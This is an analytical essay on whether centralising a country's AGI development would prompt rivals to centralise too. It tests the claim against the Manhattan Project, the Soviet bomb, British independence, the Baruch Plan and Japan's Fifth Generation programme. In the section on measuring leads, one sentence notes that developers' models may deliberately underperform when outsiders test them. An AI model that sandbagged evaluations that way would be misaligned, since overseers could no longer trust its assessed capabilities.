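# When one state centralises AI development and rivals answer with centralised projects of their own

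## The claim and how a case can test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AGI. Because such systems could shift the balance of power between states, some governance plans call for a government to merge its country's leading developers into a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric. It cites the US energy secretary, Chris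 Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

One objection to these plans is that a rival can copy them. If China answered an American project with its own, or the reverse, a policy meant to leave one governable project would leave two. The first state's lead would be smaller than it had hoped, and in each country a few people would control the most powerful technology. "Overshoot" is a useful name for this outcome, though not an established term.

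### What centralising would involve

A centralised project is a single state-run or state-backed organisation that has most of a country's leading AI researchers and most of its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). In mid-2025, private companies had the researchers and compute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no national government publicly running an AGI effort at the frontier.

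*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three ways a government could change that: nationalise the existing companies, found a new state project, or form a public-private partnership. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to dangerous AI development, oppose all three. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route that would not need formal nationalisation. The Defense Production Act lets the US president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and direct the distribution of materials and facilities. If the government used those powers to take up enough of the country's compute, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether this arrangement would survive without the support of Congress and the courts.

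Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate, expects something smoother. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government. The labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which is a little misleading because ordinary defence contracting does not merge companies. As Bostrom explains, the US government controls its arms makers by being their main buyer, granting security clearances, posting its own staff in their plants and forcing priority orders on them when it must. It usually owns no part of them, and they remain separate companies.

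Regulation also leaves developers separate. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to tell the government about plans to train models using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic in a training run) and to disclose the results of certain safety tests. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it never required any particular test, and President Trump's administration reversed it in January 2025. While the order was in force, every company kept its own staff, chips and plans. Public funding is even further from centralisation, because a state that builds computing centres for universities may well increase the number of developers.

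The involvement of private firms does not determine whether a project is centralised. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* notes that private companies took part in uranium enrichment and built lunar hardware, while the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work. A single company could also count as a centralised project if the state gave it the country's only licence to build AGI and pushed its competitors into a merger, an option that Bostrom considers. Who employs the researchers matters less than whether they and the compute are in one state-backed organisation.

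### What advocates expect from it

The case for a single project rests on four expected benefits. One is less racing between domestic firms. A developer that sees warning signs in a new model may want to pause for some months to test it, but that is hard with competitors close behind. Bostrom describes, without endorsing it, the reasoning that developers have less room for caution when pausing means losing the race to somebody less careful. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about American labs, which would have to coordinate before any of them could risk slowing down. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it. Even Barnett and Scher grant that a later slowdown would be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

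Advocates also expect centralisation to increase a country's lead, meaning how much sooner it reaches a given level of AI capability than its rivals, because scientists and chips now spread across competing companies would work on one project. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems take over AI research, since each generation would help build the next and progress could speed up sharply. A modest lead might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for the country to impose its will on all others.

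The security argument is about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a rival that steals them can catch up without doing any of the research. Situational Awareness holds that no private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and that adequate protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. Some of this benefit is possible without the merger. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the government requires security that can withstand state attackers and helps to provide it, while the companies' own executives stay in charge.

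Finally, centralisation would leave one body to govern. Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command" because, he argues, courts, constitutional limits and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. It is simpler to put inspectors and a board with the power to stop work into one organisation than into five. But having a single body also alarms critics, who fear power concentration, in which a few people gain control over AI and what it makes possible, and in the extreme case a small group seizes a state. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, democracy depends on the diffusion of power, and secretive, centralised AGI development would concentrate it.

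### From one project to two

All four benefits are easiest to defend if other states don't respond to the centralisation. The following objection applies if they do.

1. One state consolidates its leading developers.
2. A rival notices.
3. The rival reads the move as a bid for dominance.
4. It pools its own developers in response.
5. The first state's lead shrinks.
6. Each state is left with a concentrated project.

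The second step is probably the least doubtful. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for an American merger, which would be hard to do quietly. Even a secret project leaves traces, and Barnett and Scher suggest that intelligence services could track data centres and chips, and watch for experts who drop out of public view or stop publishing.

Much more depends on how the rival interprets what it sees. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the security dilemma, an idea from international relations in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, and the other reacts. They argue that the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world may set off an arms race. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two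 governments looking at the same evidence can disagree about who is ahead.

A state might want a long lead so that it has time to pause and work on safety, or so that it can dominate everyone else. The two policies look the same from outside for most of their course, so reassurances may not settle rivals' doubts, and some of the American literature states the second aim as a possibility. Barnett and Scher expect that a US national project would alarm other countries and could spur China to enter the race, not least because the project's founders might call it a Manhattan Project.

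An answering project is a centralised project that a state starts, or greatly enlarges, because another state has centralised. A rival may be alarmed and still not respond this way. It needs chips, researchers and a government able to force competing companies together, and it may lack any of these. It may also judge that its companies do better apart.

The fifth step is ambiguous: B's response might only reduce what A gains by centralising, or it might leave A with a smaller lead than it started with. Suppose country A would reach AGI twelve months before country B. A merges its developers and saves six months, so its lead grows to eighteen. B then responds. If the response saves B four months, A leads by fourteen, which is still more than the original twelve. If it saves B nine months, A leads by only nine and has lost ground by merging. The new lead is the old lead plus A's saving minus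 B's saving. Any response that speeds B up reduces A's gain, but A ends up worse off than before only if B saves more time than A did. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) allows for both outcomes.

### What only looks like an answer

Leads shrink for many reasons, some unrelated to centralisation. The most common of these is ordinary competition between firms. Chinese and American companies would copy each other's methods, hire talent and buy chips even if no government had considered merging them. Barnett and Scher expect intense international competition even where the state has little involvement with AI companies. A rival that catches up this way is not responding to centralisation, and it still has several developers rather than a single centralised project.

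The claim is harder to test when the rival would have centralised anyway. Bostrom suggests why one might: a country such as China may fear that the United States will one day restrict access to its best AI, and may therefore build its own, even if it holds shares in the American companies. He thinks this incentive is stronger under a Manhattan-style project than under his own proposal, which would let foreigners invest in AGI companies and vote their shares, but the difference is one of degree. Aschenbrenner goes further and thinks China will probably have launched a formidable effort by the time the US government acts.

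If a rival will centralise whatever the first state does, the first state gives up little by moving first, and the objection that it would provoke a race is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they were right, centralising could still provoke a race.

A rival can also reply by theft or sabotage. Theft shortens the lead but need not centralise development in the thief's own country, since stolen weights can go to several companies as easily as to one. Sabotage delays the leader. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which threats of sabotage alone hold back AI progress, if each state can see what the other is building and could sabotage it. Theft and sabotage may be more worrying than a rival centralised project, but they are different outcomes and call for different precautions. A state can also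 combine them with a centralised project, as the Soviet Union did when it used stolen American designs in its bomb programme.

### Four questions for each case

A historical case, or a present one, bears on the claim only so far as it can answer four questions.

The order of events alone does not show that the first project caused the second. The useful evidence is what the rival had planned and paid for before it learned of the first project, and what changed afterwards. Official explanations should be treated with some suspicion, because officials can cite a foreign threat to obtain money or escape control. Bostrom remarks that an AI company might fend off a shutdown by invoking Chinese competition, and a ministry or a laboratory director can make the same argument. A foreign project may also be a partial cause, enlarging or hastening a programme that already existed, which still counts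 if the enlargement was great.

A case can test the claim only if the second project was centralised, and a project's name is poor evidence of that. When Wright spoke of a second Manhattan Project, competing private companies were doing most of the work he was talking about. Better evidence is where the leading researchers and equipment were, and whether rival teams outside the project could still do comparable work. A government that responds with grants, a research consortium or a coordinating office has reacted, perhaps strongly, but it has not created a second centralised project.

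We can judge what happened to the first state's lead by comparing it, as in the illustration above, with the lead before anyone centralised and with the lead the state would have had if nobody had responded. That second lead is always an estimate. A weapon at least has a date of first test, but for AI even the present lead is uncertain because, as Barnett and Scher note, developers may deliberately make their models underperform when outsiders test them, and nobody yet knows how to put an upper bound on what a model can do.

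Judging what happened to control inside each state requires knowing who could inspect the project, who could stop it or dismiss its leaders, and whether any independent organisation had the skill to contradict its managers' reports. Bostrom values an arrangement in which company and government each hold real power and can each refuse. A merger under state command may remove that double veto, though strong outside oversight could partly restore it. The answers can differ between the two countries and change over time, as when a wartime body passes to civilian control.

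A case supports the whole claim only if the first project caused the second, the second was centralised, it shortened the first state's lead, and control ended up in fewer hands in both states. Few cases are likely to meet all four conditions. If a rival responded by spending heavily but kept its companies separate, the case is evidence that states react to each other's projects, but also evidence against the idea that they copy the structure.

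## The Manhattan Project and the bombs that followed

Advocates of a single AGI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, and historians have documented in detail how other states responded to it. The United States, with help from Britain and Canada, brought American scientists and refugees from across Europe into one secret wartime programme under an army general, Leslie Groves. It tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and used two more against Japan, at Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

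Documents from Soviet archives, which have partly opened since the late 1980s, show that the Soviet reaction was slower and odder than those dates suggest. On the dates alone, the case looks like strong support for the claim that one centralised project leads to others.

### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists thought of the atomic bomb independently. The Stanford historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that about ten kilograms of material would sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. They had not published the result when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and most Soviet nuclear research stopped. In July the MAUD committee, six physicists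 asked by the British government to study the question, arrived at 25 pounds (about eleven kilograms) of highly enriched uranium.

A Soviet agent in London obtained the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that would take two or three years to build could not help stop the advance. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information from his British agents seemed too good.

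Stalin approved a first, modest project on 28 September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb. His decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive), ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on nuclear fission, set up a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. A second decree, of 11 February 1943, established what became Laboratory No. 2. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, doubted at first that the work could help win the war and struggled to recruit people whom other wartime projects also wanted.

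In a September 1944 letter to Beria, Kurchatov described a concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad on a scale never seen before and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) reprints the letter. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, were working on the Soviet project in early 1945. In May of that year, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

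Meanwhile the intelligence kept improving. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told the Soviets about spontaneous fission in plutonium, in which atoms split without an outside trigger and can set a bomb off too early. Soviet scientists had no plutonium samples, so they could not have measured this themselves. Fuchs also described the plutonium bomb in detail. Other agents reported that the first American test was expected on 10 July 1945, with a yield of five kilotons.

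By the summer of 1945, Soviet leaders had known for years that their allies were building a bomb, but their own bomb project was still roughly the size of a large laboratory.

### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a much more ambitious decree (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). It put a nine-member Special Committee under Beria in charge of all atomic work, including research, the search for uranium at home and abroad, and the building of both the factories and the bomb. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. A new First Main Directorate would run the institutes and plants, and the committee had ten days to recommend which existing organisations should move into it. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, describe the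 committee's authority as practically unlimited.

Stalin met Kurchatov at the Kremlin on 25 January 1946. According to Kurchatov's notes, Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path, and promised that the state could provide the scientists with dachas and cars even though the country had suffered badly. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined European Russia.

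In April the government founded a weapons laboratory, known as KB-11, at Sarov, a settlement that then disappeared from published Soviet maps. The project's leaders decided to copy the American designs as closely as possible. As Goncharov and colleagues stress, the laboratory still had to do its own experiments and calculations, because nobody wanted to be held responsible for a copy that failed. The laboratory's first deadline was to have a plutonium bomb ready to test by 1 January 1948.

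The project missed that deadline by twenty months. The worst shortage was of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union had barely prospected for it and did not know where to find enough. A search party sent to Germany in May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov reckoned this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Then the first plutonium-production reactor had to close for a year.

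By 1951, more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet atomic project, according to the official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. More than 100,000 prospected and mined inside the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

### What set it off

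Stalin may have been responding to the American project, to the use of the bomb, or to neither, having meant to build one all along. The case would support the objection to centralised AI most directly if he was responding to the project, because then pooling scientists in one country would have been enough to make another do the same. There is little evidence that he was. Moscow received the MAUD report almost four years before the Soviet crash programme began. Kurchatov used the scale of the foreign effort to argue for more support, but got little. Work sped up somewhat after Beria took over the project at the end of 1944, but the modest request of May 1945 shows that it was still far from a national priority. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), one of the counterfactuals Holloway's book considers is what would have happened if Stalin and Beria had heeded their own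 spies.

The war with Germany explains much of the Soviet inaction. A government at peace, with money to spare and no army approaching its capital, might respond much sooner to the same reports. So the fact that the Soviet Union waited for a demonstration doesn't show that states usually do.

There is better evidence that using the bomb was decisive. The timing fits, and Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan. He thinks Hiroshima came as a shock, and the weapon was more destructive than the Soviets had expected. In an interview reposted as American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, he adds that Soviet leaders believed the bombing was aimed at them.

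At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, after the New Mexico test, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later recalled Stalin saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books had heard from a Russian historian, a junior official at the conference, that Stalin sent such an order at once, but the reviewer gave the story little weight because the historian's own book contained serious errors. Stalin was reacting to a working bomb in either case, but if the recollections are right, the test was enough to prompt his decision and Hiroshima only confirmed it.

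Some evidence suggests the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway. During the war, the United States and Britain chose to build one, Germany chose not to, and the Soviet Union set up its small project. Stalin expected another great war within twenty or thirty years, and after 1945 he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. An article from the Wilson Center says he was keen on the bomb as a status symbol of a great power but much less impressed by its military usefulness. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had spoken to him frankly.

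This shows that the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but it doesn't explain the pace. A government about to start a crash programme would probably have secured a supply of uranium first. By August 1945 the Soviet Union had sent its search party to Germany but still did not know where it would get most of its uranium.

Hiroshima most likely turned a Soviet programme that was already growing into a national emergency. In that sense, the Soviet project was a response to the American one. But Stalin was responding to a weapon that had destroyed two cities, and he had known for years about the organisation that built it without doing much. The American example also does not explain how he organised his own project. The Soviet state already owned the laboratories and factories, so it would have run the bomb project however the Americans had organised theirs.

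Five years later, an American announcement was enough to prompt a Soviet response. At a conference in the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but Beria did nothing because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test. Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme at the end of January 1950. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed two of them in late February. In his covering letter, Beria said that the bomb would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it. By then the Soviet Union was no longer at war with Germany and already had a centralised project able to respond. A present-day rival's position may be closer to this than to the Soviet position in 1941, although the 1950 decision gave a new task to an existing project.

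### How long the lead lasted

The American nuclear monopoly lasted a little over four years, and few people in Washington had expected it to end so soon. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Michael Gordin) collects many of the forecasts, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those made by CIA analysts in the Office of Reports and Estimates.

| When | Who | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Source |
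|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | Gordin |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist, to Congress | perhaps 6 years | Gordin |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret | Gordin |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years, so about 1951 | Gordin |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
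| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | Steury |
| July 1948 | Office of Reports and Estimates | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Steury |

The analysts repeated their last projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

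Groves, who knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone, was among the worst forecasters of the Soviet bomb. He believed the Soviets would run out of raw material because an Anglo-American trust under his direction controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a fact he could not share. The Soviets did have trouble, and sometimes used ore with a uranium content of only 1 or 2 per cent, while the United States had access to ore with 50 per cent or more. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

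Intelligence analysts discounted a clue about the Soviet uranium supply because it conflicted with pre-war geological surveys. From late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported on the production of very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the works was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

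Gordin thinks the larger mistake was to judge the Soviet economy as though an ordinary government ran it. Stalin could direct factories and labour to the bomb while his people went without, and he could strip industry from Eastern Europe. He also knew for certain that a bomb could be made to work, an advantage Steury calls incalculable. The Americans had given him that certainty, along with the Smyth Report, the official account of their project that the US government published in August 1945.

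The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, came later than planned. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet its dates. Some word of this reached the Americans. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reports that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

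Even after the Soviet response, the United States was no worse off than if it had never built a bomb. It had gone from having no clear lead to holding a monopoly for four years, and it kept a much larger stockpile afterwards. Holloway puts the Soviet stockpile at about a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. But the response ended the monopoly sooner than some American planners were counting on, and before American superiority could be decisive. A later study at Sarov concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the American arsenal could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviets had hydrogen bombs as well.

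### Britain, France and China

Britain was the second country to follow the United States in building a bomb, although it was an American ally and had started work first. The British government decided to build a bomb in the late summer of 1941, shared the MAUD findings with American scientists, and later sent people to join the Manhattan Project. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing atomic weapons information with any country. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a handful of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build the bomb alone. Britain tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and regained close cooperation with the United States in 1958, when Congress amended the act and the two governments signed a defence agreement.

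The McMahon Act restricted even intelligence about the Soviet Union, the common enemy of the United States and Britain. In a memorandum in the National Security Archive, the CIA treated its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make from their uranium as covered by the act. For that reason, it seems to have discussed only Soviet mining rates and ore stocks with the British.

Britain built its own bomb after the United States shut it out, but Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, described deeper motives in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974). She found a nearly instinctive feeling that a great power must have such a weapon, and no immediate military threat. The decision of 1941 also supports this view. Exclusion probably led Britain to build a separate bomb at its own expense, when it might otherwise have shared in American production. That left one more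 national project to bring under any common rules, and an AI project that shut out its allies could have the same effect.

China began its bomb project with Soviet help and finished it alone after Moscow withdrew that help in 1959 and 1960, so a second ally turned to an independent project after losing its partner's support. But France and China both built their bombs when several other states already had them, and it would be hard to trace either bomb back to the way the Americans had organised their wartime research.

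### "Then what?"

The essayist Gwern uses this history against today's arms-race plans in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He imagines that the United States races to AGI and gets there a year or two before China, which then knows that AGI is possible, knows increasingly well how to build it, and starts a national emergency programme. He lists some ways the United States could use its lead, including massive hacking of Chinese AI programmes, air strikes, licensing the technology to China, and doing nothing while the economy grows by 10 per cent. He asks proponents to say which one they mean and why a government would carry it out. He argues that asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan if the only workable plans it could offer are ones the government has already refused to consider.

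Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced this question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. For Germany, that was in 1944, when US intelligence discovered that the Germans would not have a bomb in time, as Houghton recounts in his doctoral dissertation. The Americans built theirs anyway and, in Gwern's view, guaranteed that everyone else would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann had a plan to keep the monopoly by bombing Moscow at once. Gwern says the plan might have worked but was never going to happen, and that the United States would have been better off not getting into that position.

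Gwern overstates how much the American project created the demand for bombs. Soviet and British physicists had reached the same idea independently, and their governments had already started work. His point about planning is stronger. According to Holloway, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a UN commission between Hiroshima and June 1946 but did not discuss the substance of the problem. In 1945 a committee advising Truman had recommended telling Stalin about the bomb and the need to discuss its control after the war, but Truman did not follow that advice. Holloway began his research believing that an open approach might have led to cooperation, as the physicist Niels Bohr had hoped. He came to doubt this, but still thinks candour would have damaged relations less.

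An advocate of an AI race can reply that a lead in AI might grow into a decisive one, whereas having one atomic bomb does not help much in designing the next. Even so, it is unclear what the winner would do with that advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, argues that planning only to reach AGI first is not enough. She wants project leaders to work out from the start how they could use a decisive advantage without violence, without ending their adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may be impossible, and says they should then turn to diplomacy.

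### The Baruch Plan

The United States made one serious attempt to put the bomb under a single governing body. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect for violations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

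Baruch took most of this from an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whose drafters had left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. He added penalties, which he wanted to be "immediate and certain" and exempt from any Security Council veto, according to an official American history on the website of OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. With a veto, a permanent member could break the rules and then block the response.

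In Moscow's view, the plan required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs until the system worked. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival proposal to ban atomic weapons, and the Soviets insisted on keeping their veto. In October, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that other countries might produce their own atomic bombs.

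In November, Molotov asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. Holloway, who discusses their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that either man thought agreement possible or even desirable, since the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb was already more than a year old and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped deny the Americans any political gain. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his either. At the end of December, the UN commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

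A single authority might have been impossible on any terms in 1946, but the order of events made it harder. The Americans proposed it after they had won the race and used the bomb, when the Soviet Union had the most to lose by stopping. If they had made the offer before Hiroshima, Stalin might still have refused, but he would have been giving up only a small laboratory programme and not the bomb that Soviet documents called "Problem Number One".

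### Who controlled the projects

Secrecy shaped who could question these projects at home. Point 11 of Stalin's decree barred any organisation or individual from interfering in the First Main Directorate's work, or even demanding information about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. Point 13 put Beria in charge of atomic espionage too, so he supervised the scientists, the factories and the intelligence he used to check the scientists' reports.

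Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa then withdrew from the committee. Beria kept representatives in every plant, but he had no independent experts to consult and seems never to have known whether to believe his own. When a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium that was warm to the touch, he suggested that somebody might have heated it. After the first Soviet test, he hurried to ask a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two looked the same.

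The concentration of power ended in June 1953, when the party leadership abolished the Special Committee at the same meeting at which it had Beria arrested. One of the charges against him was that he had authorised a hydrogen bomb test without the premier's approval. Holloway infers from this that Beria was treating the weapons complex as a personal fiefdom. Decisions about nuclear weapons then passed to a wider group of party leaders. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship before it had a bomb project, so the case is weak evidence of what such a project would do to a state with working courts and rival parties.

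The American record is more reassuring. The McMahon Act harmed the alliance with Britain, but it moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. The CIA memorandum that withheld figures from the British was a covering note for estimates that the committee's chairman had asked to see twice a year. Secrecy still kept American agencies from pooling what they knew about the Soviet bomb, and Gordin finds that this made their forecasts worse. The air force tended to predict an early Soviet bomb and the navy a late one, each in line with its own interests.

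Britain was a democracy, but secrecy kept its bomb programme largely outside democratic control. Attlee kept the January 1947 decision to build an atomic bomb from most of his cabinet, and Parliament heard about it only in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

There was no commercial nuclear industry in 1942, so the US government could assemble the Manhattan Project from university laboratories and contractors that had no atomic business to lose. Private companies already build frontier AI and earn money from it, a difference from the history of nuclear weapons that Hastings-Woodhouse also notes. A state that merged these companies would be taking apart an existing industry. Its rival would also have an option Stalin lacked, because it could let its own companies compete and still advance. We cannot infer from the history of the bomb whether a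 government with that option would centralise.

Success was also unmistakable, because an atomic test is an explosion that scatters radioactive debris a rival can detect. Burr, an archivist of nuclear history, recounts that on 9 September 1949 the director of central intelligence reported abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific to Truman, and that his first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. Truman announced the Soviet test two weeks later. AGI has no agreed test, so a rival might respond to an imagined advance or miss a real one. Gordin points out that even with the bomb, forecasters who agreed on "five years" often meant different things, such as a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. But everyone recognised Hiroshima. If it took an event that clear to set off the Soviet crash programme, a gradual advance in AI might provoke a weaker response,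 or one at an unexpected time.

Finally, the bomb needed a material that was hard to make. The Soviets had a stolen design, but they still needed four years, hundreds of thousands of workers and a great deal of uranium to build it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because a rival without enough of them will struggle however much it knows. The uranium bottleneck slowed the Soviets, but it also made Groves confident enough to predict a monopoly of up to twenty years.

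## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the programmes that answered it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year effort to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with something close to human intelligence. Within three years, American companies, the US Defense Department, Britain and the European Community had each started a large computing programme, while Japan was still years away from a finished prototype. They reacted much sooner than the Soviet Union, which started its crash atomic bomb programme only after such a bomb had destroyed a city. The Japanese case is the closest precedent in computing for a race between national AI projects, though the parallel is less exact than it looks.

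### What Japan announced

Engineers of the time sorted computers into generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that held a whole processor. Japanese companies had followed American and British designs through the earlier generations. In the mid-1970s MITI began looking for a direction of its own, and in 1979 it gave a computing research centre a three-year contract to study the question with industry and universities. Some of the findings came out a month before the announcement, in the Japan Information Processing Development Centre's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981).

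The government went ahead in 1982, founding the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo with several Japanese computer companies to lead the work. The military had no part in the project, and ICOT planned no commercial product. It offered its results to researchers abroad, partly to answer the complaint that Japan exploited foreign knowledge without contributing any.

ICOT based its project on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules as axioms and the computer answers a question by proving a statement from them. In most other programming, the programmer writes out the steps for the computer to follow. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's, a logic program can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The researchers hoped to divide such proofs among many processors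 working at once. They measured speed in logical inferences per second and aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. The plan allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for a complete prototype.

The project eventually produced five working parallel machines, a programming language for them, and software that included a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. It also trained a generation of Japanese researchers. But the machines failed commercially because ordinary computers improved so fast that they overtook ICOT's specialised ones. A deeper problem with the software was that, to run efficiently in parallel, ICOT's languages made the computer commit to one line of search and drop the alternatives. It could therefore miss a proof that existed, which removed much of logic's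 original appeal.

The whole effort, which ran until 1994, cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. Its spending in any one year was less than 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion in 1982.

### The American companies

American companies answered with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces it partly to Michael Dertouzos, director of the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dertouzos said that when he heard of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming", and he wrote to the heads of computer companies. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Florida to discuss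 joint research. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency.

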